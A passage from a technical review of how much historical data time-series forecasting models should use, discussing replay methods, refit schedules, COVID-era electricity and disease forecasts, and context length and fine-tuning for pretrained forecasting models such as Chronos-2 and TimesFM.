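| Weather | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.341 | 0.342 |

The average reduction was about 8% for the TCN but only 0.7% for SegRNN. On seven of the eight datasets, SegRNN without CEP was more accurate than the TCN with CEP, so choosing a better network usually mattered more than adding CEP.

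The pool made no difference on road traffic with any network. Zhan and colleagues explain that traffic fluctuated often but only slightly, so the method was right not to create new copies. The pool also made almost no difference to most one-step-ahead forecasts. At that horizon, a network with ordinary updates had the lowest error on five of the eight datasets, and a version of replay had the lowest on the other three. They conclude that forecasts this short do not need sophisticated methods for handling gradual drift.

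### When the pool fails to recognise or keep a regime

The mean and spread are a very coarse description of a regime. Suppose a household starts charging an electric car at night and shifts its other electricity use so that each day keeps the same mean and spread, but the peak moves from 7 p.m. to 2 a.m. The pool cannot distinguish the new pattern from the old one. Even a change in spread would not create a new copy, because the test in step 3 uses only the mean.

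A smooth seasonal change can also fail to trigger a new copy. Suppose the shop whose demand peaks in July forecasts 30 days at a time, and the pool calculates addresses from 60-day windows. The address follows the season, so apart from noise, the latest mean is never more than about 19 units from the stored one, well below the threshold of roughly 30 units for a new copy. A single copy would then train on each season in turn, with no protection against forgetting.

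Even if a winter gets its own copy, the default deletion rule may remove it before the next winter. A copy that makes one forecast a day for 90 days is deleted after 135 idle days, but the next winter is 275 days away. Keeping it would require raising the limit from 1.5 to at least 3.1. The café's copy for a month-long bridge closure would need a limit of about 36 to last three years.

Zhan and colleagues recommend a higher limit for yearly seasons and suggest moving idle copies to disk instead of deleting them. Their results give little reason to delete anything unless memory is short. The average squared error was 0.765 without deletion and 0.762 with the full method, and for the smallest networks the whole pool took up only about a third of a megabyte.

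The tests provide little evidence about yearly seasons. The 15-minute transformer series, including one with an 18% gain, cover only 150 days, so no season could recur a year later. The weather series covers four years, and the pool changed the error on it by between −0.4% and +1.4%. Zhan and colleagues also did not test a pool that creates new copies but never returns to old ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving a new regime its own copy, with a temporarily different learning rate, rather than from reusing an earlier copy.

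### Keeping a fixed memory alongside a recent one

A forecaster that can store some old examples can reserve part of its memory for them so that new data never replace them. Hallak and Kem (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay*, tested this on hourly data from 12 air-quality stations in Beijing. Each station trained a network on its own data and shared only its parameters, which a central server averaged into a common network. This arrangement, called federated learning, suits organisations that cannot pool their records.

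The network first trained on data from March 2013 to March 2014. Each station then permanently stored a representative 10% of that year's examples and kept a second, rolling memory of the latest 300 examples. When forecast errors stayed high, all the stations trained on recent data mixed with replayed examples, about 80% of which came from the permanent memory.

Hallak and Kem scored each method by its root mean squared error over the following three years plus the amount its error on the first year had risen by the end. Lower scores are better. The last column averages nine tests, which covered temperature, fine particles (PM2.5) and wind speed over the next 6, 12 and 24 hours.

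| Method | Temperature, 24 hours | PM2.5, 6 hours | Wind speed, 24 hours | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.250 | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.188 |
| Recent data only | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.189 |
| EWC | 0.243 | 0.153 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| LwF | 0.243 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| Ordinary replay | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.176 |
| Two-tier replay | 0.201 | 0.108 | 0.155 | 0.156 |

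Two-tier replay had the best score in all nine tests, and its average score was 11.4% lower than ordinary replay's (lower is better). Ordinary replay kept old and new examples in one memory of fixed size, so the first year's examples gradually disappeared.

The score favours methods that rehearse the first year. It combines the error on the three-year test with the change in error on the first year. Each season returns several times in the three-year test, so that error already reflects any benefit from remembering earlier seasons. Adding the first-year change counts memory a second time, although nobody needs new forecasts for 2013. Hallak and Kem's table does not separate the two parts, so it does not show how much of the 11.4% comes from more accurate forecasts.

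The permanent memory also covers only the first year. If a new pattern appeared in the second year and then went away, its examples would remain only until 300 newer ones replaced them. The supplier could prevent this loss by adding some examples from every winter to the permanent memory.

The rule for starting an update is very sensitive. A station raises an alarm when two consecutive forecasts each have an error that exceeds the median by more than a robust estimate of one standard deviation, and a single alarm makes all 12 stations retrain. With normally distributed errors, about 16% of forecasts would exceed that level even if nothing had changed. If the errors were also independent, at least one station would raise an alarm about a quarter of the time.

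Frequent updates can make forecasts worse. For wind speed, the network that was never retrained after the first year scored better at all three horizons than the one updated with ordinary replay.

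## Results from retail, electricity, travel and public health

Frequent updates harmed the wind-speed forecasts but seem to make little difference in retail. The retail tests changed only the refitting schedule. Other applied studies changed the length of the history or the structure of the model, and a result about one of these choices is not enough to decide the other two.

### Retail: how often to refit

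Zanotti compared refitting schedules on two sets of sales records. One contains daily sales for 28,298 product-store combinations at Walmart between 2011 and 2016. The other contains weekly sales of 15,053 products by 46 mostly online retailers between 2020 and 2024. The ten models ranged from linear regression to neural networks, and all were "global" models, meaning that each trained on all the series in a dataset at once. The schedules ranged from refitting every week to not refitting at all during the test year.

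Never refitting the models raised the scaled root mean squared error by less than 5% compared with refitting them every week. Accuracy did not differ significantly between schedules on the Walmart data, and refitting less often than weekly was significantly more accurate on the online sales. The schedule had a larger effect on forecasts of the range of possible sales, which retailers use to set safety stocks. On the Walmart data, these forecasts became steadily less accurate as refits became rarer, but the loss was at most 5% to 6%.

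Compared with weekly refits, refitting every two weeks nearly halved computing time, monthly refits often cut it by 75%, and a single fit cut it by 90%. These savings mostly reflect the number of fits, which falls from 52 a year to 26, 12 and 1. But for neural networks on the Walmart data, the savings levelled off at about half. For a retailer of roughly Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates average computing costs of $750,000 with weekly refits and $250,000 with none.

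Zanotti also looked for the best retraining schedule for each series. For point forecasts, it was usually every three to four weeks on the Walmart data and every eight to ten weeks on the online sales data. These intervals are imprecise because chance largely determines which of ten schedules comes first when their errors are nearly equal.

A retailer that orders stock weeks ahead also needs the forecast for a given date not to change much each time the model runs. In a follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti measured these changes on the same data and on 2,557 daily series from finance, industry and other fields. Refitting less often kept point forecasts as stable or made them more stable, since every refit produces a slightly different model. This result is useful mainly because accuracy held up too, as a stable forecast can still be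 wrong.

On the Walmart data, the errors of exponential smoothing, which fits a separate model to each product, grew steadily as refits became rarer. Zanotti suggests that global models are less sensitive to infrequent refitting because they learn from many series at once. In *The cost of ensembling* (2025), Zanotti found that averages of several global models also stayed accurate when the models were refitted less often, and that averaging two or three models was often nearly as accurate as averaging more.

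These results don't show that a retailer can safely drop old data, because every refit used all the sales up to that date. Even the least-updated model had the full history except for, at most, the latest year. The models also kept receiving recent sales as inputs, which let them follow a rise in demand with old parameters. Zanotti also points out that demand in both datasets was stable. To test the value of old data, a retailer would have to keep the refitting schedule fixed and compare the full history with, for example, the latest year at every refit.

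Motamedi, Dawson and colleagues (2021), in *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage*, used two and eight years of data to forecast daily demand for platelets, a blood product that hospitals must use within days, at four hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario. With two years of data, models that also used patient information, such as the number of patients with abnormal test results, beat models based on past demand alone. With eight years, a simple autoregressive model (ARIMA) did nearly as well as the models with patient information. The ARIMA model had no seasonal terms, so the longer history probably helped by making its estimates more stable rather than by providing more examples of seasonal patterns.

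### Electricity: monthly refits on a growing history

Refitting more often helped in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, which forecasts hourly demand over the next four days. One dataset covers the grid of the German state of Baden-Württemberg from 2015 to 2025, and the other covers 200 local feeders there from April 2023 to March 2025. On both datasets, a transformer network refitted every month on all earlier data beat the same network trained once a year.

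The two results may have different causes. For the state grid, the yearly model already had about nine years of data when the test began, and 11 more months would add only about a tenth. The gain probably came from following recent changes, such as new appliances. For the feeders, the first model could train on only 11 months of data. By the last test month, the refitted model had 22 months, including a second summer and autumn. Its advantage may therefore come as much from having more data as from having newer data.

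Monthly refitting took little computing time for the state grid, at about 12 minutes per fit on a single graphics processor, or under two and a half hours a year. For the 200 feeders, it took about 19 hours a year.

The table gives mean absolute errors for the monthly refitted models and for two methods that need no fitting. The simple rule repeats the load from the same hour of the most recent day of the same type (working day, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday). Errors in real use would be higher, because the benchmark used weather data that would not be available at forecast time.

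| Method | State grid (MW) | Local feeders (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, refitted monthly | 143.6 | 3.18 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM), refitted monthly | 186.0 | 3.49 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 186.5 | 3.22 |
| Simple rule | 355.3 | 5.51 |

A separate test varied how much past data Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series, received. With one week of data, it barely beat the simple rule. It did much better with two weeks or a month, but the maximum of 8,192 hours was only slightly better than a month.

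Chronos-2's context covers at most 341 days, which may explain part of its weakness on the state grid. Its errors were largest around public holidays, and just before Christmas its context does not reach back to the previous Christmas. The transformer had trained on at least eight Christmases. Adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays lowered Chronos-2's error only to 180 MW.

### Electricity demand during lockdowns

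In spring 2020, forecasters faced conditions that were absent from their historical data. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) report in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* that French models built on calendar and weather inputs performed poorly from the start of the lockdown. Their main remedy was a Kalman filter, which adjusts a model's coefficients after each new observation, with larger adjustments when the coefficients are more uncertain. They also used data from Italy, where lockdown had begun about a week earlier, to anticipate how French demand would change. These methods significantly reduced the errors.

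Another option is to add an input that describes the new conditions. *Interpretable modeling for short- and medium-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) tested a COVID-19 input in day-ahead forecasts from March to May 2020, training the models for each forecast on all data up to the previous day. The input made forecasts worse in March, when few days had been affected, but improved them for almost all methods in April and May.

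A well-chosen input can reduce the amount of new data needed. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) corrected existing forecasts with a linear formula based on how much people moved around. The formula needed very few lockdown observations. Mobility also tracked the change in demand better than electricity prices or confirmed case counts did.

Old data could still help if forecasters picked the right days. With offices closed, weekday electricity demand began to resemble weekend demand. In *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021), three neural networks trained only on weekends from before the stay-at-home order had average errors of 3.85% to 4.13% over the next ten weeks, compared with 5.32% for the benchmark. This method discards five-sevenths of the history, including the most recent working days, to train on days that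 resemble those being forecast. It worked even though the history contained no earlier lockdown.

Melbourne had two lockdowns in 2020. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) dates the first from 23 March to 30 May and the second from 2 August to 27 October. When the second began, a 60-day sliding window would have contained no days from the first, and a 90-day window would have contained nearly four weeks of it. Even the full history would have included lockdown demand only from autumn, while the second lockdown started in winter.

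### Keeping, dropping or downweighting the unusual months

Once restrictions end, forecasters must decide what to do with the lockdown data. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024) compares several strategies on two series that COVID-19 disrupted, one of them from Australian tourism.

Suppose the kiosk sold an average of 100 sandwiches a day over 300 ordinary days and then 60 a day during a 60-day lockdown. The kiosk forecasts sales after the lockdown from a weighted average of all 360 days. The table leaves out daily noise, which matters little with this much data.

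| Treatment of the lockdown days | Forecast | If sales return to 100 | If sales settle at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep with full weight | 93.3 | 6.7 too low | 3.3 too high |
| Keep with half weight | 96.4 | 3.6 too low | 6.4 too high |
| Drop | 100.0 | correct | 10.0 too high |

Dropping the lockdown days is best if the old conditions return completely. If some customers keep working from home, including the lockdown days helps, but only because they happen to move the forecast in the right direction. The right weight for those days depends on the level at which sales settle, which the kiosk's owner doesn't yet know.

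Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar describe adding an input that marks the interruption, which keeps the data without mixing the two periods. The kiosk's model would then forecast 100 on ordinary days and 60 in another lockdown, and keep any seasonal pattern it learned earlier. The weakness of this method is that it assumes ordinary conditions will be the same after the interruption as before. If the change partly lasts, the model's stated range of likely sales will be too narrow.

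Treating the interruption as missing data also preserves the earlier seasonal pattern, but someone has to judge when the interruption began and ended. A highly adaptive model doesn't require that judgement and follows sales down and back up, but it retains little information from earlier seasons and may fit noise. Downweighting is a compromise, but most forecasting software does not support it directly. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar note that averaging forecasts from the other methods has a similar effect, although some of those methods forecast what will happen and others forecast what would have happened without the interruption.

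### Travel: refitting, respecifying or holding

Harrison Katz, who leads a data science group at Airbnb, describes similar decisions at a company that forecasts bookings and cancellations across thousands of markets. In *How we knew COVID was over*, Katz compares three responses to a forecast that has started to go wrong: refitting the model, respecifying it (changing its structure, inputs or assumptions), and holding (leaving it alone).

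One early refit made the next two forecasts too high. A large event had pulled bookings forward in one market, so sales ran above the forecast for a quarter. The team refitted the model before the scheduled date, and the model treated that quarter's sales as normal. The problem ended only when the event dropped out of the training window.

Waiting would have let later quarters dilute the event, though it would have stayed in the data. If a model uses exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 on the latest quarter, a quarter 20% above normal raises the next forecast by 6%. After two ordinary quarters, the effect falls to 2.9%. With an equally weighted average, waiting would not help until the event left the window, unless the window was still growing.

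After the pandemic, the problem was the structure of Airbnb's forecasting model. Forecasts for markets with little data drew on data from markets with long, stable histories, on the assumption that comparable destinations behave alike. When travel recovered, some markets came back quickly and others stayed flat for several quarters, so sharing data pulled all the forecasts towards an average that fitted none of the markets.

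After refitting alone, the error was still about three times its pre-pandemic level, and the estimates swung from quarter to quarter. The team then changed which markets the model drew on, favouring neighbours and markets with a similar recovery. On held-out recovery data, this cut the error by a little over half compared with refitting, to within a couple of points of its pre-pandemic level. These figures are consistent if the pre-pandemic error was roughly five points or less, since the remaining error would be about 1.4 times as large.

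This is a company's account of its own work. It gives ratios without the underlying errors, and its chart of the early refit uses synthetic data. It doesn't test how much history to keep, because the successful change affected which markets shared information, not how far back the data went.

Cancellation timing shifted during the worst of the pandemic, and one forecast still assumed the shifted pattern well after customers had returned to normal. Routine refits did not remove the assumption because it was part of the model's structure. The team found it only after the forecast had missed in the same direction for some time.

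Katz's rule is to keep the model unchanged if a miss is within its normal range, respecify it if misses are one-sided and growing, and otherwise refit it. But one-sided misses can also come from a training window that is too long. When the office opened next to the kiosk, a 100-day average would have been too low day after day, and a shorter window would have fixed this without any change to the model's structure. Different training windows are therefore worth trying before rebuilding a model.

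### Public health: COVID-19 and influenza

The clearest case in which old data made forecasts worse comes from Ontario. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, divided 190 weeks of COVID-19 case counts into three periods, ending in February 2021, February 2022 and October 2023. They made a two-week forecast from the end of the record, using an ARIMA model and XGBoost (another boosted-tree program).

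Both models had their lowest percentage error when trained on the third period alone. Adding earlier periods increased the error of both, and XGBoost's error rose most when it was trained on the second and third periods together. Zou and colleagues attribute the increase to differences between the periods in transmission, policy and how the province recorded cases. If fewer infected people get tested, for example, the same number of reported cases can reflect a much larger outbreak.

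The evidence covers only one series and one forecast date, and a different date might have favoured a different training window. The third period also lasted 20 months, so even the shortest training window contained every season at least once. The result supports dropping data from the early pandemic, but not training on only the last few months.

In other tests on the same data, ARIMA adapted faster after a turning point, while the tree-based models performed better at longer horizons. A weighted average of the models, with separate weights for each horizon, had the lowest error for forecasts one to six weeks ahead.

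Unlike early COVID-19, influenza causes winter epidemics that recur in a fairly similar form. But forecasters in the annual challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had little history to use in 2023. They predicted hospital admissions recorded by a reporting system that had started in 2020. Influenza had almost disappeared during the system's first two years, so the data covered only one typical season.

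In *Flusion*, Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) supplemented the new admissions data with two longer records. One was the rate of laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions at selected hospitals. The other was an estimate of the share of doctor visits due to influenza, calculated by multiplying the share of patients with flu-like symptoms by the share of laboratory tests that were positive. They trained boosted-tree models on all three records and many locations together, then averaged the forecasts with those of an autoregressive model trained only on the new admissions data.

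They left out the two seasons affected by the 2009 influenza pandemic and the two in which COVID-19 suppressed influenza. They also scaled up the older hospital rates, because the system had missed more cases in its early years. Correcting for such a change in measurement can make old data usable again.

Flusion was the most accurate entry in the 2023/24 flu forecasting challenge, which typically attracts more than 20 teams. Ray and colleagues found that its success came mainly from a boosted-tree model trained jointly on several records and locations. This supports using longer records, but part of the benefit came from combining data across locations, which a forecaster could also do with a short history.

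*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Three neural networks forecast US influenza admissions one to four weeks ahead, first using about three years of admissions data, then adding up to 20 years of records on flu-like illness. The LSTM networks process a series one step at a time, and TinyLSTM is a smaller version.

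| Network | Average error, admissions only | With records of flu-like illness | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.00329 | 0.00269 | 18% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.00320 | 0.00295 | 8% |
| TinyLSTM | 0.00262 | 0.00237 | 10% |

The extra records helped all three. They may have done so by covering many more past winters, by giving the network a second signal about the current winter, or both. Network size mattered as much as the extra data. TinyLSTM with three years of admissions was slightly more accurate than the larger LSTM with both sources.

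### What distinguishes the cases

The table compares five of the cases. The third column counts the observations of the forecast quantity in one yearly cycle.

| Case | Did earlier conditions still apply or return? | Data per cycle | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart sales | Yes, demand was stable | About 10 million, from 28,298 series | Any refitting schedule, on the full history |
| German state grid | Yes, with gradual changes | About 8,760, from one series | Monthly refits on the full history |
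| Airbnb after the pandemic | Only partly, as markets recovered differently | Not reported | A new structure |
| COVID-19 in Ontario | No | 52, from one series | The latest 20 months |
| US influenza | Yes, except in pandemic seasons | About 2,760, from 53 locations | Longer records without the unusual seasons |

The results best fit the explanation that old data help when earlier conditions return. Old data helped forecast influenza but hurt forecasts of COVID-19, even though both are respiratory diseases with weekly counts and both studies used boosted trees. The ING server also fits this explanation, because a model that had never been refitted became accurate again when the server's processor use returned to its old pattern.

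The amount of data per cycle affects how many cycles a model needs, but many observations can still cover too few cycles. Walmart's 10 million observations a year include only one Christmas. Data on more products make the estimate for that Christmas more precise but don't show how much Christmases vary from year to year. Influenza data have the same limitation because all 53 locations go through the same national season, so only longer records can show how mild and severe winters differ.

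Model flexibility had less predictable effects. Ontario's earlier data hurt XGBoost more than ARIMA, even though more flexible models usually need longer windows. That rule assumes the extra data are still reasonably relevant. XGBoost's only inputs were past case counts, so it could not account for 100 cases meaning something different in 2021 than in 2023. In electricity price forecasting, too, a few old spikes seem to have caused much of the harm from long windows.

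The influenza models successfully used the same kind of trees on a much longer history. Ray and colleagues removed the seasons that followed different rules, corrected the older measurements and gave the trees inputs that described the season and recent trends. Similar preparation might have made Ontario's early pandemic data less harmful, but Zou and colleagues tested only whether to include each period without changing its data.

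## How much history to give a pretrained forecasting model

Most of the methods so far fit a model to the forecaster's own records. The developers of a pretrained model such as Chronos-2 instead train it once, on a large collection of series from many fields. The forecaster then supplies only the recent past of a new series as context, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) says that such models "change the order of operations", because training happens before the forecaster supplies a series.

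*$t_0$* (2026) describes a model of this kind with about 102 million parameters. It reads a series in blocks of 32 values and learns to predict each block from the ones before it. Training took 28 hours on four graphics processors and covered 540 billion values. The same report ranks pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. The best one, TimesFM 3.0, has 54% less error than a rule that repeats the last season.

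The electricity supplier would no longer have to refit its model every Monday, but it would have to decide how much history to put in the context. At the end of October, a 90-day context would contain no cold days, like the 90-day training window. Some pretrained models accept predicted temperature as an extra input, but the context would still not show how strongly this supplier's customers respond to cold. The model may not have learned a typical response during pretraining either. Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) note in *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* that Chronos-2 learned to use such inputs entirely from synthetic series. It is therefore unlikely to have learned how heating demand typically responds to cold.

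### How far back a context reaches

Most pretrained models limit the number of values in the context, so the number of days it covers depends on how often the series is recorded. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) lists limits of 2,048 values for the released version of TiRex-2, 8,192 for Chronos-2 and 16,384 for TimesFM 2.5.

| Time between values | 2,048 values | 8,192 values | 16,384 values |
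|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7 days | 28 days | 57 days |
| 15 minutes | 21 days | 85 days | 171 days |
| 1 hour | 85 days | 341 days | 683 days |
| 1 day | 5.6 years | 22 years | 45 years |

With hourly data, only the largest of these contexts includes the same season a year earlier, and with 15-minute data none of them does. TabPFN-TS, which treats each past time step as a row in a table, is recommended for at most 50,000 rows, or nearly six years of hourly data.

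Averaging hourly values into daily ones fits many more years into the context but removes the pattern within the day. The model in *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025) combines coarse and fine resolutions. Its context can hold 512 hourly values alongside the latest 512 one-minute values, so about a thousand values cover three weeks instead of 17 hours. A model that combined 512 daily values with 512 hourly ones in the same way could include the supplier's last winter.

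### Where longer contexts stop helping

*Chronos-2* (2025) reports that extending the model's context from 2,048 to 8,192 values in a second stage of training improved accuracy most on GIFT-Eval, which has many frequently recorded series with long seasonal periods.

The $t_0$ report tested shorter contexts on twelve forecasting tasks. With 1,024 values, the model's error was within 5% of its error with up to 8,192. Cutting the context to 64 values raised the error by 42% for hourly series but by only 3.7% for series recorded daily or less often. Sixty-four days include nine weekly cycles, while 64 hours include fewer than three daily cycles. For COVID-19 deaths, the last 64 days gave a 22% lower error than the full 182 days, because the early pandemic had followed a different course.

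Obermeier and colleagues found that errors on energy data stopped falling once the context reached about 2,000 values, or three weeks of 15-minute data. This suggests that three weeks are enough for daily and weekly cycles. Their longest context was 8,000 values, or 83 days, so the test could not show whether data from a previous winter would have helped.

The benefit of a longer context also depends on how regular the series is. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) forecast Poland's hourly electricity demand a day ahead. Chronos-2's percentage error fell from 6.7% with five days of context to 4.4% with 26 days. On second-by-second traffic counts, TimesFM's error fell from 36% with three minutes of context to 21% with 21 minutes, then rose to 22.5% with 41.

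In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) compared contexts of 6, 12 and 24 hours for day-ahead forecasts in Texas. They first trained all the models on local data from 2017. The table shows TimesFM's mean absolute error as a percentage of the peak value.

| Context | Solar power | Wind power | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
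| 6 hours | 4.28 | 4.45 | 3.05 |
| 12 hours | 3.95 | 4.05 | 2.90 |
| 24 hours | 3.71 | 3.84 | 2.82 |

Extending the history from 6 to 24 hours cut the error by 13% for solar and 14% for wind. For demand, extending it from 12 to 24 hours lowered the error by only 0.08 percentage points, and one of the other models became slightly worse. A longer history should help solar forecasts because six hours of data ending at midnight miss most of the day's sunlight.

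These results apply only to daily cycles. The longest context covers a single day, so it excludes the same weekday a week earlier and the previous winter. Any seasonal information the models used had to come from their training on 2017 data.

### A year of context for district heating

Spoek and colleagues came closer to testing a yearly season. They forecast hourly heat demand a day ahead for a district heating network in Munich, using contexts from one day to one year. Both Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS did best with 12 weeks. At that length, TabPFN-TS had a root mean squared error of 11.4% of average demand, and a full year of context did not lower it. Chronos-2 was not tested with a full year because its context is limited to 341 days of hourly data.

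The models also received the actual temperature for the day ahead, which explains much of the seasonal variation. The test covered one week each in January, April and August 2024, and none of these was the first cold week of autumn. The 12 weeks before the April test ran from late January into spring, so the recent context included both cold and mild days. The supplier's situation in October would be a harder test of a short context.

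Spoek and colleagues then used Chronos-2 with a 12-week context to forecast all of 2024 and compared it with models trained once on 2023 data. Its error was 15% lower than that of the best trained model in Munich and 8% lower in Flensburg. Munich's network was expanding, and its distribution of heat demand changed about twice as much between the two years as Flensburg's. A larger gain in Munich would be expected if a moving context helps a model follow such changes, but two cities are too few to establish this, and regular refits would have helped the trained models too.

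A moving 90-day context also worked well in the load study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Chronos-2's percentage error over a full year was 7.7% for Swiss postal-code areas, about half that of tree models trained on fixed 90-day blocks.

### When older data follow the opposite rule

*Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts* (Bulut, 2026) simulates daily returns to isolate the harm from outdated context. The returns tend either to continue the previous day's move (positive dependence) or to reverse it (negative dependence). At the stronger of two signal levels, the expected return after a 1% gain is 0.4% under positive dependence and −0.4% under negative dependence.

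Bulut compared pairs of 256-day histories. One history in each pair followed the current rule throughout, and the other followed the opposite rule until a switch 16, 64 or 128 days ago. To make the second history, Bulut flipped the sign of alternate returns before the switch, which turns continuation into reversal without changing the size of any move. The returns since the switch are identical in both histories, and so is the distribution of the next return. If a model forecasts worse from the second history, the older data must be the cause.

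The test used five pretrained models and three processes: a linear process, a process whose response levels off after large moves, and a linear process with volatility like that of a US stock-index fund in 2024. Each process had 1,024 independent paths. A model's forecasts counted as useful on a path if their expected absolute error, averaged over the three switch dates, was lower than the error from always forecasting zero.

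At the stronger signal, conflicting older data reduced the share of paths with useful forecasts in all 30 comparisons (five models, three processes and two directions of change). With consistent histories from the market-like process, forecasts were useful on 80% to 96% of paths, so the models could learn the rule when it stayed the same. At the weaker signal, where a 1% gain changes the next expected return by only 0.12%, forecasts from the switched histories were useful on fewer than half the paths in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and the other was inconclusive.

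The table shows average gains over a forecast of zero, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point of return), for the market-like process with the stronger signal. Negative values mean that forecasting zero was better.

| Model | Negative rule throughout | Switched to negative | Positive rule throughout | Switched to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v3 | 4.9 | −4.2 | 4.8 | −4.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.0 | −5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
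| Moirai 2 | 2.1 | −4.0 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| TimesFM 3 | 3.8 | −4.5 | 4.8 | −1.3 |
| Toto 2 | 3.8 | −3.1 | 3.7 | −1.2 |

A simple regression shows why the losses are so large. Suppose the rule became positive 64 days ago, so that 65 of the 256 returns fit the new rule and 191 fit the old one. A regression on all 256 would estimate a dependence of about 0.4 × (65 − 191)/256, or −0.2. After a 1% gain, it would forecast a fall of 0.2%, although the expected return is a gain of 0.4%.

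Every pretrained model did somewhat better than a regression on the full context, which lost 6.1 basis points on average, so the models seem to have partly discounted the older data. A regression on the latest 65 returns gained 1.5 basis points on average. It lost 5.8 when the switch was 16 days old and most of its data still came from the old rule, but gained 5.4 when the switch was 64 days old.

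Most of the models also did better after a change to positive dependence than after a change to negative dependence. At 128 days after the switch, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 were useful on about 65% of paths if the new dependence was positive and about 43% if it was negative. Bulut's experiment does not identify the cause. One possible cause is that the series used in pretraining continue their moves more often than they reverse them.

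### Why a shorter context did worse on real returns

Bulut tested the obvious remedy, a shorter context, on the daily returns of 56 assets. Each model forecast the next day's return on 434 dates from January 2025 to September 2026, once from the latest 256 returns and once from the latest 64.

The shorter context raised every model's mean absolute error, by between 1.77 basis points for Toto 2 and 4.58 for Chronos-2. No pretrained model beat a forecast of zero at either length. The zero forecast had an error of 154.8, and the best pretrained model, TabPFN with 256 returns, had an error of 155.1.

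The two findings are compatible because their older data differ. Bulut made the older data in the simulation follow the opposite rule. In the market data, nobody knows whether the 192 discarded returns followed a different rule, and discarding them leaves the model with only a quarter of the observations.

The kiosk's condition for keeping old data gives a rough idea of where the balance lies. For a simple regression with 64 recent and 192 older returns, the older ones lower the error if the dependence has changed by less than about

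√(1/64 + 1/192) ≈ 0.14

In the simulation, the dependence changed by 0.8 at the stronger signal and 0.24 at the weaker one, so the old data made the estimates worse. If the dependence in real returns always stays between −0.05 and 0.05, it can change by at most 0.1. The longer history would then give better estimates even after a complete reversal.

The market test is weak evidence that returns from many months ago help predict tomorrow's. Since a forecast of zero beat every model, the longer context may have helped mainly by making the forecasts less erratic. Bulut suggests that models with fewer observations may react more to recent shocks, and shortening the context did more damage after large moves, adding 4.1 to 13.6 basis points. Bulut planned this comparison after seeing the results for the longer context and calls it exploratory.

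A forecaster who knows when conditions changed may not have to choose between a short history and a long one. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, gave pretrained models information about known change points. This improved forecasts of infectious diseases, and of financial volatility around US interest-rate announcements, without retraining. Like the input that marks lockdown days, this method keeps the old data but separates them from the new.

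### Fine-tuning on the forecaster's own data

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on the forecaster's own series. The model can then learn a yearly pattern that is too long to fit in its context, if the training data cover the whole year and an input such as the date or temperature identifies the season. Fine-tuning on only the last 90 days would bring back the supplier's original problem, and it could also overwrite useful patterns from pretraining.

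Za'ter and Hodge measured how the gain depends on the amount of data. The table shows TimesFM's day-ahead errors, again as a percentage of the peak value.

| Share of 2017 data used for fine-tuning | Solar power | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.25 | 7.77 |
| 20% | 8.36 | 5.11 |
| 60% | 7.73 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 3.71 | 2.82 |

Fine-tuning on the full year cut the error by 60% for solar power and 64% for demand. For solar power, most of the improvement came from the last 40% of the data. A larger share of the year may also have covered more seasons, so the test does not separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of more seasons.

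The errors without fine-tuning probably overstate how much a pretrained model needs fine-tuning. This version of TimesFM accepted only 512 values, less than two days at five-minute intervals, and received no weather inputs, whereas the heating forecasts in Munich used 12 weeks of context and the temperature.

Fine-tuning had mixed results in tests by Obermeier and colleagues on 54 energy series. Chronos-2's median error, relative to the average size of the values, was 0.573 without fine-tuning and 0.599 with it. Adding weather and calendar inputs without fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.472. Yet the fine-tuned version was the most accurate of 13 models and settings in 18% of the individual comparisons, more often than any other. Its median error on power-grid data was 0.385, compared with 0.441 for the unchanged model without extra inputs. On national and industrial demand, its error was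 higher than the unchanged model's, at 0.140 compared with 0.041.

Those tests used the default fine-tuning settings for every series, which may explain some of the failures. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that well-chosen settings can improve accuracy significantly, especially for long-term forecasts, where pretrained models tend to be weaker without fine-tuning.

A lighter alternative is to leave the model's parameters fixed. *Instance-Adaptive Prompts as Context for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) trains a short artificial input, adapted to each series, to replace a longer context. How well this works depends on how much the underlying model benefits from longer contexts.

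### Retrieving similar periods

Retrieval adds selected parts of the past without including everything in between. The system in *TS-RAG* (2025) works as follows:

1. Convert the current context into a list of numbers that summarises its pattern.
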